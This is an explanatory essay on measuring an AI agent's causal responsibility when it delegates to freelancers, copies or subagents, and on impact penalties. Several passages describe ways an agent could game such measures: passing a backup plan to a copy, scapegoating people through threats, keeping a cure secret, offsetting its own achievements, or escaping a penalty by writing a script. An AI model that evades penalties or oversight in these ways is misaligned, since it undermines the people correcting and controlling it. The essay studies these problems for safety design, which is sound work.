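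Suppose an agent thought there was a 20% chance that a freelancer would misread its brief and delete the archive. If the freelancer misreads the brief, the hiring is a but-for cause of the loss, and its degree of responsibility is 1. If not, nothing is lost and the degree is 0. The agent's blame for hiring is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If the freelancer does delete the archive, the hiring's degree of responsibility is 1, but the agent's blame is still 0.2.

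A second possible cause lowers the degree of blame. Suppose the agent also thought there was an even chance that a clean-up job would purge the archive at the same moment, independently of the freelancer. If both happened, the hiring's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, because the loss would depend on the hiring only if the clean-up job had not purged the archive. The degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.15.

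If the agent hires five freelancers with the same brief, and each has an independent 20% chance of misreading it and deleting the archive, the chance that at least one deletes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. That is the agent's blame for the decision to hire all five. But if we assume that everyone who misreads the brief deletes the archive at the same time, the agent's blame for each separate hiring is about 0.13, less than the 0.2 for hiring just one person. Scoring the hirings one at a time makes the riskier plan look safer, so we have to score the whole plan, as with the three copies.

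These calculations use what the agent actually believed, so an ignorant agent gets less blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who treats a patient with a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and by that standard the blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, or with what the doctor believed after the death, and legal theorists have considered all three relevant. For an agent that never looked at a freelancer's reviews, we would probably want to use the probability it would have assigned after reading them. Someone then has to decide how much checking is reasonable before hiring a person for a small job.

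Someone can also be fully to blame for an outcome without being responsible for it at all. In the firing squad, a marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0. An agent could be in the same position if it hired a freelancer, certain that he would delete the archive, but somebody else deleted it instead.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and available alternatives out of their definitions, though they say both seem necessary for moral judgements. An agent's blame of 0.2 would be the same whether it hoped the freelancer would misread the brief or hoped he wouldn't. It would also be the same whether every other way of freeing disk space was riskier or the agent could have emptied its own temporary folder.

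### Narrowing the list of causes

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The archive would still exist if the developer had never trained the model, or if nobody had made the chips it ran on. The Halpern-Pearl definition has the same problem, because it counts every but-for cause as a cause.

To narrow the list of causes, Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are. In their account, a contingency can show that something is a cause only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. If someone lights a match and starts a fire, both the match and the oxygen in the air are but-for causes. A world in which nobody lit the match is normal, but one without oxygen is not, so only the match counts. In a laboratory chamber that is usually kept free of oxygen, the oxygen counts too.

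In most cases, the chip maker's contribution is like the oxygen. Chip makers normally make chips, and a world in which this one didn't is less normal than ours. The developer's contribution is usually similar. But if the developer skipped a safety test that others routinely run, a world in which it ran the test would be more normal than ours, and skipping the test would count as a cause, provided the test would have prevented the loss.

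The ranking can also explain why responsibility often fades along a chain of events. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match sets fire to rum on board a ship, the ship is destroyed, its insurer suffers a huge loss, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match led to the death only because of several unusual conditions, from the rum lying close by to the executive's unstable state of mind. The insurer's loss led to the death through only the last of these conditions, so it is a much better candidate for the cause. By this reasoning, length alone doesn't weaken responsibility in a chain of delegation. If an agent instructs a copy, which instructs another copy, and each reliably does as it is told, no unusual conditions are involved, and the first instruction is as good a cause as the last.

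People's judgements about causes seem to depend on norms. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which participants read about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Only the assistants are allowed to take them. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, participants were more inclined to call the assistant a cause, though the assistant had done the same thing. A company could therefore change who seems to have caused the loss of an archive by rewriting its rules on who may delete folders.

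Some philosophers think selecting causes in this way is a mistake. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the selection "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already describe the objective structure, and that the idea of an actual cause is useful partly because it is selective. When an archive is lost, the full list of conditions suits an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat. Someone who has to decide whom to charge needs a shorter list, and can't produce it without deciding what each party ought to have done.

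Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can turn any cause into a non-cause. The ranking can draw on how often things happen, morality, agreed conventions or law, and these may conflict. If most agents hired freelancers without checking their references, doing so would be statistically normal but might still be careless.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a related case, in which a homeowner asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water some flowers, and the neighbour doesn't. They suspect that the neighbour is no less morally to blame, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and shift some of the causal responsibility to the owner for choosing that neighbour. An agent that picks a freelancer with a record of mistakes is in the owner's position, and so is an operator that uses an agent known to delegate carelessly.

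Not every norm can help us identify causes. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" can't, because we have to know who caused the problem before we can tell who broke the rule. The operator's instruction not to delete other teams' data has the same defect, since deleting data involves causing its loss. An instruction not to give contractors write access would help, because we can check whether the agent followed it without first knowing what caused the loss.

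We can also narrow the list by asking what each party could foresee, which the degree of blame measures. Suppose a developer expects its agent to destroy an archive in one job out of 10,000. The developer's blame for the loss of this particular archive is then 0.0001. But if the agent will do a million jobs, the developer can be practically certain that some archive will be lost, and its blame for that outcome is close to 1. Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The first suits a dispute between the agent's operator and the team that lost its data, while the second is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the developer should have released the agent.

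### Decisions made in sequence

The examples so far involve only a few acts each, but an agent that works for hours makes many decisions, and each may respond to what others have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapted these measures to such cases. The process in their title is a standard model in which several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next. An agent's *information state* is whatever it bases its next action on. Triantafyllou et al. rewrote this model as a structural causal model, so that one can change an action and recompute everything that follows.

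The Halpern-Pearl definition can give strange results when one agent reacts to another. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so all three versions of the definition make the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The definition would treat an AI agent just as unfairly if the agent moved an archive to a safer folder while being watched by an intruder who would have followed the archive anywhere.

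Their own definition works in three steps:

1. Find a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if the agents had acted differently, with no action in the set to spare.
2. For each action in the set, check whether the agent would have had the same information state in the imagined course of events as it actually had.
3. If so, the action is part of the cause. If not, it is part of the contingency.

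In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim. The bodyguard's choice is therefore not in the set and not a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also noticed that an agent could lower its responsibility score by having a backup plan. Suppose an agent sends a brief on Monday and would send another on Tuesday if the archive were still there. In their version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, every action in the contingency counts. To save the archive, we would have to remove Monday's brief and hold back Tuesday's, so the agent's score is 1/2. Without a backup plan its score would be 1, so the more determined agent is rated less responsible. They corrected this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency, which makes the score 1 in both cases.

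This correction depends on where we draw the agent boundary. If a copy was going to send Tuesday's brief, the first agent's score is 1 if we count the copy as part of that agent, but 1/2 again if we count it as a separate agent. An agent could therefore regain the lower score that the correction was meant to remove, just by giving the backup plan to a copy.

The researchers tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, looking at games that one team failed to win. In at least half of the games where that team made twelve moves in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition put at least two moves in the cause that belonged in the contingency, and the but-for test put in at least three. The largest total change in the players' responsibility scores from correcting such errors in any one game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. The new measure also averages over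 many causes, so somebody has to choose the weights. In one game, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the researchers took more information into account.

This method would be hard to use on real agents at present. The researchers assumed they knew every player's strategy and every chance event, and they found the causes by trying all the alternatives. Even a five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 combinations of a cause and the changes that would have turned the draw into a win. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and nobody knows its strategy in the form the method requires.

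### Groups with redundant members

Another way to deal with redundant causes is to score the group. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, did this for robots and pedestrians moving around a grid. They measure how far a group reduces the moves open to somebody else:

(moves open if the group had acted as expected − moves actually open) / moves open if the group had acted as expected.

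In their simulations, the expected behaviour is to stand still. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0 individually, although they score above 0 as a group.

We can apply the measure to the server too. Suppose the other team has four ways to recover its archive, and two of the agent's copies each block the same two. If only one copy had done nothing, the team would still have had two ways, so each copy scores (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If both had done nothing, the team would have had four, so the pair scores (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. As with impact penalties, the result depends on the baseline. If we expect copies to lock every folder they work on, the pair scores 0 as well.

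It would also be a mistake to hold everyone present responsible, so George and colleagues look for the smallest groups that make a difference. They start with individuals who can reduce someone else's available moves without help, then look for groups that do so only together, and finally for those who add to the effect only when others are already blocking the way. In a scene with a robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three pedestrians by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. In 750 randomized cases with eight agents each, group effects were most common when the agents were close together and pushing aggressively across a junction. The simulated agents didn't learn or react to one another, so we can't tell how the measure would work on delegates that do.

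A group's score also has to be divided if each member is to pay a share. George and colleagues suggest using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. We imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to two cars that approach an icy junction and both fail to brake, which makes a crash certain. The first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it had braked, and the second a 60% chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the first had failed to brake, it would have been 0.6, and if only the second had, 0.2. The shares are therefore:

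- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided together.

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has degree 1, for a total of 6. Mu and Najib's formula gives each of them a 1/6 share. The degrees can be used to identify whose vote was decisive, but the shares are more suitable for splitting a bill.

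If each of the agent's three copies could have refused to send its command, the same formula gives the agent 3/4 of the responsibility, for launching them, and each copy 1/12. The agent's share grows as it launches more redundant copies. With one copy, the agent and the copy would each have 1/2, and with 99 copies the agent would have 99/100.

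## Effects that run through another agent's response

A degree of responsibility assigns a single number to an agent's act, regardless of how the act had its effect. But an act can affect an archive both directly and through other people's reactions. If an agent locks a folder before a freelancer starts work, the lock may block a delete command, and it may also make the freelancer stop and ask whose folder it is. Researchers have worked out how to separately measure the effect that comes through the freelancer's reaction. Deciding whether an impact penalty should include that effect is harder, because including it and excluding it both give the agent a bad incentive.

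### Isolating the reaction

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from intensive care. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have lived if the AI had recommended E. E might be the better treatment, or it might be no better but the clinician would have overridden it and chosen something that worked. The *total counterfactual effect* is the probability of survival under the alternative action minus the actual outcome, which is 1 for survival and 0 for death. It can be equally high in both cases.

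The *agent-specific effect* is the part of an action's effect that passes through the responses of chosen other agents. To find it, we need three versions of events:

1. The agent takes the alternative action, and everyone reacts as they naturally would.
2. The agent takes the action it actually took, and everything happens as it actually did.
3. The agent takes the action it actually took, but the chosen agents behave as in version 1 and all other agents behave as in version 2.

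The effect is the probability of the outcome in version 3 minus its probability in version 2. The agent's first action is the same in both, so any difference must come from the chosen agents' reactions. Because version 2 records real events, this is the counterfactual form of the measure, which suits an investigation. The general form compares two possible actions without reference to any particular event.

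Take the lock again. The agent didn't lock the archive, and the freelancer typed a delete command and destroyed it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lock would have made him ask first and then leave the archive alone. If he had typed the command anyway, there is a 60% chance that the lock would have blocked it. The two chances are independent. Then locking the archive would have had these effects on its survival:

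- The total effect is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
- The freelancer-specific effect is 0.5. Here we leave the archive unlocked but let him behave as he would have done on finding a lock.
- The effect with his behaviour held fixed is 0.6. Here we lock the archive but have him type the same command.

The last two numbers add up to 1.1, not 0.8. In 0.3 of cases (0.5 × 0.6), either his caution or the lock alone would have saved the archive, so adding the two effects counts those cases twice.

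*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, proves a formula whose parts do add up to the total effect. The total equals the effect through all later decisions, minus the change from undoing the first action while leaving those decisions as they are. With the lock and the cautious freelancer, the archive's chance of survival is 0.8. If we remove the lock but keep him cautious, it falls to 0.5, a change of −0.3. The effect through his decisions is also 0.5, so the total effect is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

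This formula attributes to the freelancer all the cases in which either safeguard would have been enough. We could equally count the lock first, which would give it 0.6 and leave him 0.2. So the 0.5 of the effect said to run through the freelancer depends partly on which safeguard we count first.

In one of the group's simulated sepsis cases, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 to put the patient on a ventilator, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. By the formula, 45.6% of that effect would have come from what the clinician and the AI did next, and 54.4% from changes in the patient's condition.

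### Why the numbers are hard to get

An older method, *path-specific effects*, comes close to isolating the clinician's reaction. It removes the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the patient, so that the patient's condition depends on C while the clinician reacts to E. It also holds the AI's later recommendations at their actual values. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a clinician who ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. Treatment E might have changed the patient's condition, and therefore the clinician's later decisions, but the measure always gives 0 for this clinician because the arrow is missing. If we restore the arrow, the measure can give a positive number for a clinician who never overrides the AI. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors because it takes the clinician's reactions from a complete simulation in which the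 AI recommended E and everyone, including the AI, kept reacting.

Records of past behaviour, however many we have, usually can't determine the chance that a different instruction would have prevented a particular mistake. Suppose a freelancer deletes the wrong folder after 80% of vague briefs and 20% of clear ones. This time the brief was vague and he deleted the archive. The chance that a clear brief would have prevented this could be anything from 75% to 100%. It depends on how many of the mistakes he would make after a clear brief he would also make after a vague one, and nobody can give him both briefs on the same occasion to find out.

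Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*. We put the possible values of each variable in some order and let one random number represent all the luck that affects it. In any given circumstances, a larger random number must never move the variable down the order. For the freelancer, this means luck bad enough to cause a mistake after a clear brief would also cause one after a vague brief, so the answer is 75%. The assumption seems reasonable for a freelancer who is merely careless, but less so for one who asks questions when a brief is vague and stops thinking when it is clear.

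They first tested the measure on six simulated agents that cross a network in four moves and try to finish with two at each of three end points. In 500 failed runs, they found 854 single actions that an agent could have changed to raise the chance of success by at least 0.75. They knew the correct agent-specific effects because they had written the simulation. Their estimates remained fairly accurate when they misjudged the agents' rates of random movement by up to 0.05, but using the wrong order for the possible moves sometimes caused much larger errors.

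The second test was a simulation of sepsis treatment over up to 20 rounds, in which an AI chose among eight treatments and a simulated clinician sometimes overrode it. The researchers varied how much the clinician trusted the AI and looked at 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 0.8. The effect through the clinician (the clinician-specific effect) shrank as trust grew, and vanished when the clinician trusted the AI completely. The path-specific measure was still nonzero at complete trust, although the clinician no longer decided anything. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An auditor who looked only at total effects would often have thought that the AI missed a better treatment, even though the alternative would have helped largely by changing what the clinician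 did.

The 40% shows that the distinction can make a large difference to an investigation. It is not an estimate for hospitals, because the clinician in these tests was a program with a known strategy and the researchers had selected failures that one different action would probably have prevented.

### Dividing the effect among several agents

If several agents react, the effects through each of them may not sum to the combined effect. Suppose the agent failed to label a disk as shared. The freelancer moved the archive to the recycling area, and another company's agent emptied it that night. With a label, the freelancer would have left the archive alone with probability 0.8, and the other agent would have kept the recycled files with probability 0.5, whatever the freelancer did. Either response would have saved the archive. The effect is 0.8 through the freelancer and 0.5 through the other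 agent, which sum to 1.3, but the effect through both is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The follow-up paper divides the combined effect by the *Shapley value*, the same averaging over orders that can divide responsibility for a crash between two cars. The share of agent j is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include j, of

w(S) × (effect through S and j together − effect through S alone),

where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. Here n is the number of agents and |S| is the number in the group. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j if all n agents join in a random order. With two agents, both weights are ½, so the shares are:

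- freelancer: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6
- other company's agent: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.3

These add up to 0.9. A theorem from 1985 shows that the Shapley value is the only method with four properties: the shares add up to the total, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, agents that add equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions rise. People who accept all four properties have to accept these shares, but they may still disagree about whether a share of an effect is also a share of the blame.

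Triantafyllou and colleagues tried the method on 600 failed sepsis treatments with 8,728 alternative actions. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it. As in the earlier tests, the clinician's share fell to zero as trust in the AI rose.

Their other test resembles delegation more closely. A language model acted as the planner, telling two simulated robots which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one robot to disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner then sent that robot to the green delivery point. The method attributed the whole agent-specific effect to the robot and none of it to the planner.

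The planner gets a zero share because it can't change anything in the grid directly. When the method lets only the planner react, it keeps the robot's original moves, so the new instruction makes no difference. When the method lets the robot react, the robot already moves as if it had received the new instruction, so the planner's reaction adds nothing. An AI agent that works entirely by instructing others would likewise get a zero share of any effect that passes through its reactions, however skilfully it had directed them. That would be a serious defect in a rule for attributing effects to a delegating agent. An investigator can avoid it by also asking what would have happened if the planner had given a different instruction, as the researchers did in a separate experiment.

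The method also takes a lot of computation, because twenty subagents can form more than a million groups. The researchers used two or three agents and a few dozen time steps.

They suggest using the result to assign blame more precisely. In the sepsis case, the clinician could perhaps have foreseen what a different treatment would do to the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond to it. If we leave out the part of the effect that would have run through the AI, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame. Similarly, an agent that writes a reasonable brief might be excused for a freelancer's unpredictable reaction to it. But the excuse depends on what the agent could have foreseen, which the measure doesn't capture. An agent that has hired the same freelancer fifty times has much less of an excuse than one hiring him for the first time, because it has seen how he reacts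 to briefs.

### Clinginess

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide before any investigation whether the agent will be penalized for what others do in response to it. The but-for test can't settle this, because it counts the agent as a cause of the deletion whether the agent types the delete command or persuades a freelancer to type it.

If an agent is penalized for everything that follows from its acts, it has a reason to control what other people do. Researchers call an agent *clingy* if it has an incentive to stop other people from having effects because its penalty includes those effects. A penalty that compares the world with its starting state creates this incentive. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where an agent with such a penalty interfered when a conveyor belt was carrying sushi to a hungry person.

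Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing removes this incentive, but the agent still has an incentive to prevent others from reacting to its work. Suppose we ask an agent to find a cure for cancer and penalize it for any other changes it causes in the world. If it publishes the cure, doctors will use it to treat millions of people, which would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent can avoid most of the penalty by finding the cure and keeping it secret.

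In 2018, researchers looked for a comparison that would count an agent's own effects against it, but not other people's. They generously assumed that the agent can identify every other agent around it, knows what each would do in any hypothetical situation, and predicts the consequences of its own acts perfectly. They considered three situations, each more realistic than the last.

In the simplest, the agent and a person each make one choice, at the same time. The agent should pay for

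effects(person's choice, agent's choice) − effects(person's choice, agent does nothing).

This works because the person can't react. Whatever the person does appears on both sides and cancels out.

Next, suppose the agent and the person both act many times, but nothing either of them does changes which actions are available later or what those actions do. The person can now watch the agent and respond. For example, an agent clears some disk space, and a colleague notices and starts a project that wipes old records. The colleague wouldn't have started the project if the agent had done nothing, so the simple comparison penalizes the agent for the lost records. To fix this, we can compare the agent's plan with a case where the agent does nothing but the colleague behaves as if the agent had carried out the plan. The colleague's project then happens in both cases and cancels out. In the terms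 of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the penalty is now the total effect minus the part that runs through the colleague.

In real life, earlier acts also change what later acts can do, so subtracting the effect that runs through the other person alone fails as a remedy. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, where a person can reach it, and the person decides to break it. If we imagine the agent doing nothing while the person behaves as if the vase had moved, the person strikes at empty air and the vase survives. The comparison therefore attributes the breakage to the agent, even though the person chose to break the vase. The same thing happens if an agent gives a freelancer access to a server and he deletes an archive out of spite. Without the access, his delete command would have failed, so the effect that runs through him alone is 0, and subtracting it still attributes the whole loss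 to the agent.

Under the proposed solution, the agent goes through its plan one step at a time and compares two simulations at each step, one in which it acts and then stops, and one in which it stops just before acting. It is penalized for effects that appear only in the first simulation, provided they also occur when it carries out the whole plan. This condition avoids penalizing the agent for harm that a later step prevents. For example, if an agent pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the vase doesn't break, but it would break in a simulation that stops after the push. The aim is to penalize the agent once for each effect it produces directly, and not for people's later decisions.

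If this works, it prevents clinginess but creates a different problem, which researchers call *scapegoating*. An agent that isn't penalized for what people do can avoid penalties by getting people to act for it. Instead of breaking the vase itself, it can threaten someone into breaking it. If it can act directly on the person's body or mind, it can also coerce them in other ways.

So the designer faces a trade-off. Penalizing the agent for people's reactions gives it a reason to restrain them, and exempting those reactions gives it a reason to work through people. The exemption amounts to assuming that the agent can't corrupt anybody. It does little harm if the agent already has good aims. But impact penalties exist because an agent might have bad aims, and in that case a penalty with this exemption prevents very little.

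### Objections to the trade-off

Researchers disagreed about how bad the first half of the trade-off is. Stopping everyone from acting would be an enormous change, so a penalty that counts people's reactions should count that too. The agent might do better by acting in ways that few people react to. It would then avoid putting undue pressure on anyone, which is what we want.

The reply was that it is hard to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without creating other problems. Penalizing every difference from the world in which the agent did nothing would tie the future to one course of events. Suppose an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Everything people do afterwards is a difference from the world in which they died, so the agent has an incentive to undo what it achieved. Researchers call this *offsetting*, and Krakovna and colleagues produced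 it in simulation. When an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke, penalties for departing from inaction could lead it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

In the imagined world where an expensive AI agent does nothing, its developers would probably decide that it was broken and build another one. The comparison would then be between the original agent's effects and its successor's.

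The objection does show that an agent which is penalized for people's reactions won't necessarily try to stop everyone from acting. But the agent could still restrict people in smaller ways, which is a more plausible danger and much harder to spot. It could keep a cure secret, which would prevent millions of reactions without force or any change that people would notice. On the shared server, it could remove a colleague's access rights or fail to report a fault.

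Another objection was that the step-by-step comparison, in its original form, missed delayed effects, such as the breaking of a vase that the agent has put on a conveyor belt. Forbidding the agent to put vases on belts wouldn't solve this, because in a vase factory the belt may just carry them to the next stage of production. Calculating the penalty correctly requires knowing what the belt does in the particular task. If some chains of events are too complicated to model, the agent has an incentive to act through them.

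The solution was again to run both simulations further into the future. The penalty then covers the vase on the belt, but it also covers the case where a person breaks the vase after the agent has pushed it within reach. The step-by-step comparison was supposed to leave out that reaction. A simulation that follows causes forward treats the belt and the person alike, so someone has to specify the difference in the penalty if it should apply to one and not the other.

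One suggestion would have extended the exemption to anything in the environment that can react to the agent, human or not, so a designer wouldn't have to decide what counts as a person. But a clean-up script also reacts to its surroundings, so the agent could escape the penalty by writing one.

### Coercion and ordinary influence

We might try to exempt people's reactions from the penalty unless the agent forced them. This would require a test to distinguish an agent that forces somebody at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which somebody breaks a vase for their own reasons. The 2018 work did not produce such a test. It concluded that any solution probably requires difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, but left open the possibility of a neater solution, perhaps based on something like the Shapley value.

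The Shapley value is unlikely to be enough by itself. Suppose an agent wants a freelancer to delete an archive and can either offer him double his usual fee or threaten to publish his private messages. Either one gives a 90% chance that he will delete it, and without them he would leave it alone. The total effect, the effect through the freelancer and everyone's Shapley share are the same for the offer as for the threat, so a penalty calculated from these numbers must also be the same.

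We could add a variable for what the freelancer stands to lose by refusing. If he turns down the offer, he misses out on a fee, and if he resists the threat, he loses privacy he already has. But he might need the fee to pay his rent, and then refusing the offer could hurt him more than the embarrassment would. Somebody would still have to decide which losses an agent may use to persuade people. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long argued about when pressure or deception makes a choice unfree, and a penalty that relied on their answers would no longer be neutral about values. Part of the appeal of impact penalties was that they might work even if we failed to teach an agent what people value.

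Some cases need less careful judgement. A designer can list methods such as threats, bribes and false statements, and count whatever people do as a result fully as the agent's own effect. Such a list leaves gaps, because the agent could still choose a freelancer who never asks questions and send him a brief that is true and polite but easy to misread.

### Later baselines

Later work on impact penalties has mostly been about baselines and delayed effects, but the choice of baseline also affects how an agent treats other people's reactions.

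Forward simulations usually have the agent take one action and then do nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that the agent then can't get credit for completing a safe plan. If it jumps, the simulation leaves out its preparations for landing. A responsible delegator has the same problem. An agent that sends a brief on Monday and always checks the freelancer's plan on Tuesday looks the same in the simulation as one that never checks. The paper suggests simulating what the agent would really do next. But the agent could then excuse a risky brief by planning to watch the freelancer closely, so the penalty would favour supervision.

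*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out a problem that simulations don't solve. If a task requires an action with a delayed side effect, a step-by-step comparison penalizes the agent when it acts and gives it no incentive to prevent the effect afterwards. For example, an agent that has to leave through a door has no reason to close the door behind it. On the server, an agent that had to hire a freelancer would have no reason to phone him on Tuesday after learning that he had misread the brief. The paper therefore recommends comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to phone him. But the agent is then also penalized for everything people go on to do in response to its work, so it has a continuing reason to restrain them.

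*Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a compromise in which the penalty compares the world with one where the agent stops acting from now on, but only looks ahead over a limited period. Within that period, the agent has some incentive to undo its own effects, and the penalty doesn't count later effects. The paper suggests this may be acceptable, because we often want an agent to clean up after itself promptly. Undoing changes from long ago is more dangerous, since other people may have made decisions that depend on them. If an agent moved an archive last year and three teams have since built programs that read it from its new location, moving it back would cause more trouble than leaving it there. Choosing the period means deciding how long people's reactions should count, since a harmful brief that takes effect just after the period ends adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

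*Attainable utility preservation* is meant to avoid the trade-off without determining who caused what. An attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present state if it tried. The designer picks a set of goals, which need not include anything people care about. For each goal, the agent is penalized for any difference, up or down, between how well it could achieve the goal after acting and after doing nothing. Supporters argued that scapegoating therefore gains the agent nothing. If the agent threatens a freelancer into giving it control of the server, its ability to achieve many goals rises as much as if it had seized the server itself, so it receives the same penalty.

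They also expected less clinginess. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions belong to the new baseline, so it gains nothing by suppressing them. Before it acts, though, it still has a reason to prefer actions that provoke fewer reactions. In moderation this resembles ordinary consideration for others, but the agent might also restrict people in advance so that they couldn't react much. One proposed remedy was to penalize any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal. That would rule out locking colleagues out of the server merely to keep the penalty low, but not locking them out when this also helped to free disk space. Because the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, it may not cover abilities that the agent builds into a separate system.

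## When another's free choice ends an agent's responsibility

Lawyers and moral philosophers have long used one person's free choice to mark where another person's responsibility stops. For the freelancer who deleted the archive, the argument would be:

1. If someone freely and knowingly brings about a result, the result is theirs and not that of anyone who acted earlier.
2. The freelancer deleted the archive freely and knowingly.
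3. So the deletion is not the agent's.

The first premise comes from *Causation in the Law*, a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wanted to explain how judges and ordinary people pick one cause from the many conditions a harm depends on. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze carries the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out when a second man, who isn't working with him, deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused the forest fire, not the first. In both versions the forest would have survived without the cigarette, so the but-for test gives the same result for both. Lawyers call the second man's deed an *intervening act*.

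English courts still reason this way. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an informed adult who had chosen to inject himself. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug.

The man with the petrol wanted a forest fire, but a freelancer who misreads a brief doesn't want to destroy anything, so the agent can't use the premise as a defence in accidents of that kind. Hart and Honoré also specified that the two men weren't working together, whereas a delegate works for the delegator by definition. Both differences are problems for the argument even before we consider harder cases.

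### Hired killers and unlocked doors

Almost everyone holds both a hired killer and the customer who paid him responsible for the death, and criminal courts convict both. The first premise implies that only the killer is responsible, because he chose freely and knew exactly what he was doing.

Hart and Honoré answered that a person can be responsible for a harm without causing it, for example by giving someone else a reason or an opportunity to do it. They used "cause" more narrowly than we have used "causal responsibility", and in their sense only the killer causes the death. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that this is why criminal law has separate rules for accomplices. If the customer didn't cause the death, a court can convict him only of taking part in the killer's crime.

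With this answer the premise stands, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. If "the result is theirs" means only that nobody else caused it in the narrow sense, the agent may still be responsible for procuring the deletion. If it means that nobody else is responsible, the hired killer is a counterexample. Either way, an agent that pays a freelancer to delete another team's archive is in the same position as the customer who hires the killer.

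A delegate's free choice is more likely to end an agent's responsibility when the delegate departs from the task for his own reasons, but there are exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator who was alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the court made the decorator pay, because locking the door was meant to keep thieves out. A rule against giving contractors write access has a similar purpose. If an agent breaks that rule and a contractor deletes an archive out of spite, the contractor's spite doesn't excuse the agent.

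Without such a rule, we have to ask whether a free choice differs from any other risk. Suppose an agent can move the archive either by hiring a freelancer who has a 20% chance of deleting it out of spite or by using an old disk that has a 20% chance of failing. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the agent's degree of blame is 0.2 for either plan.

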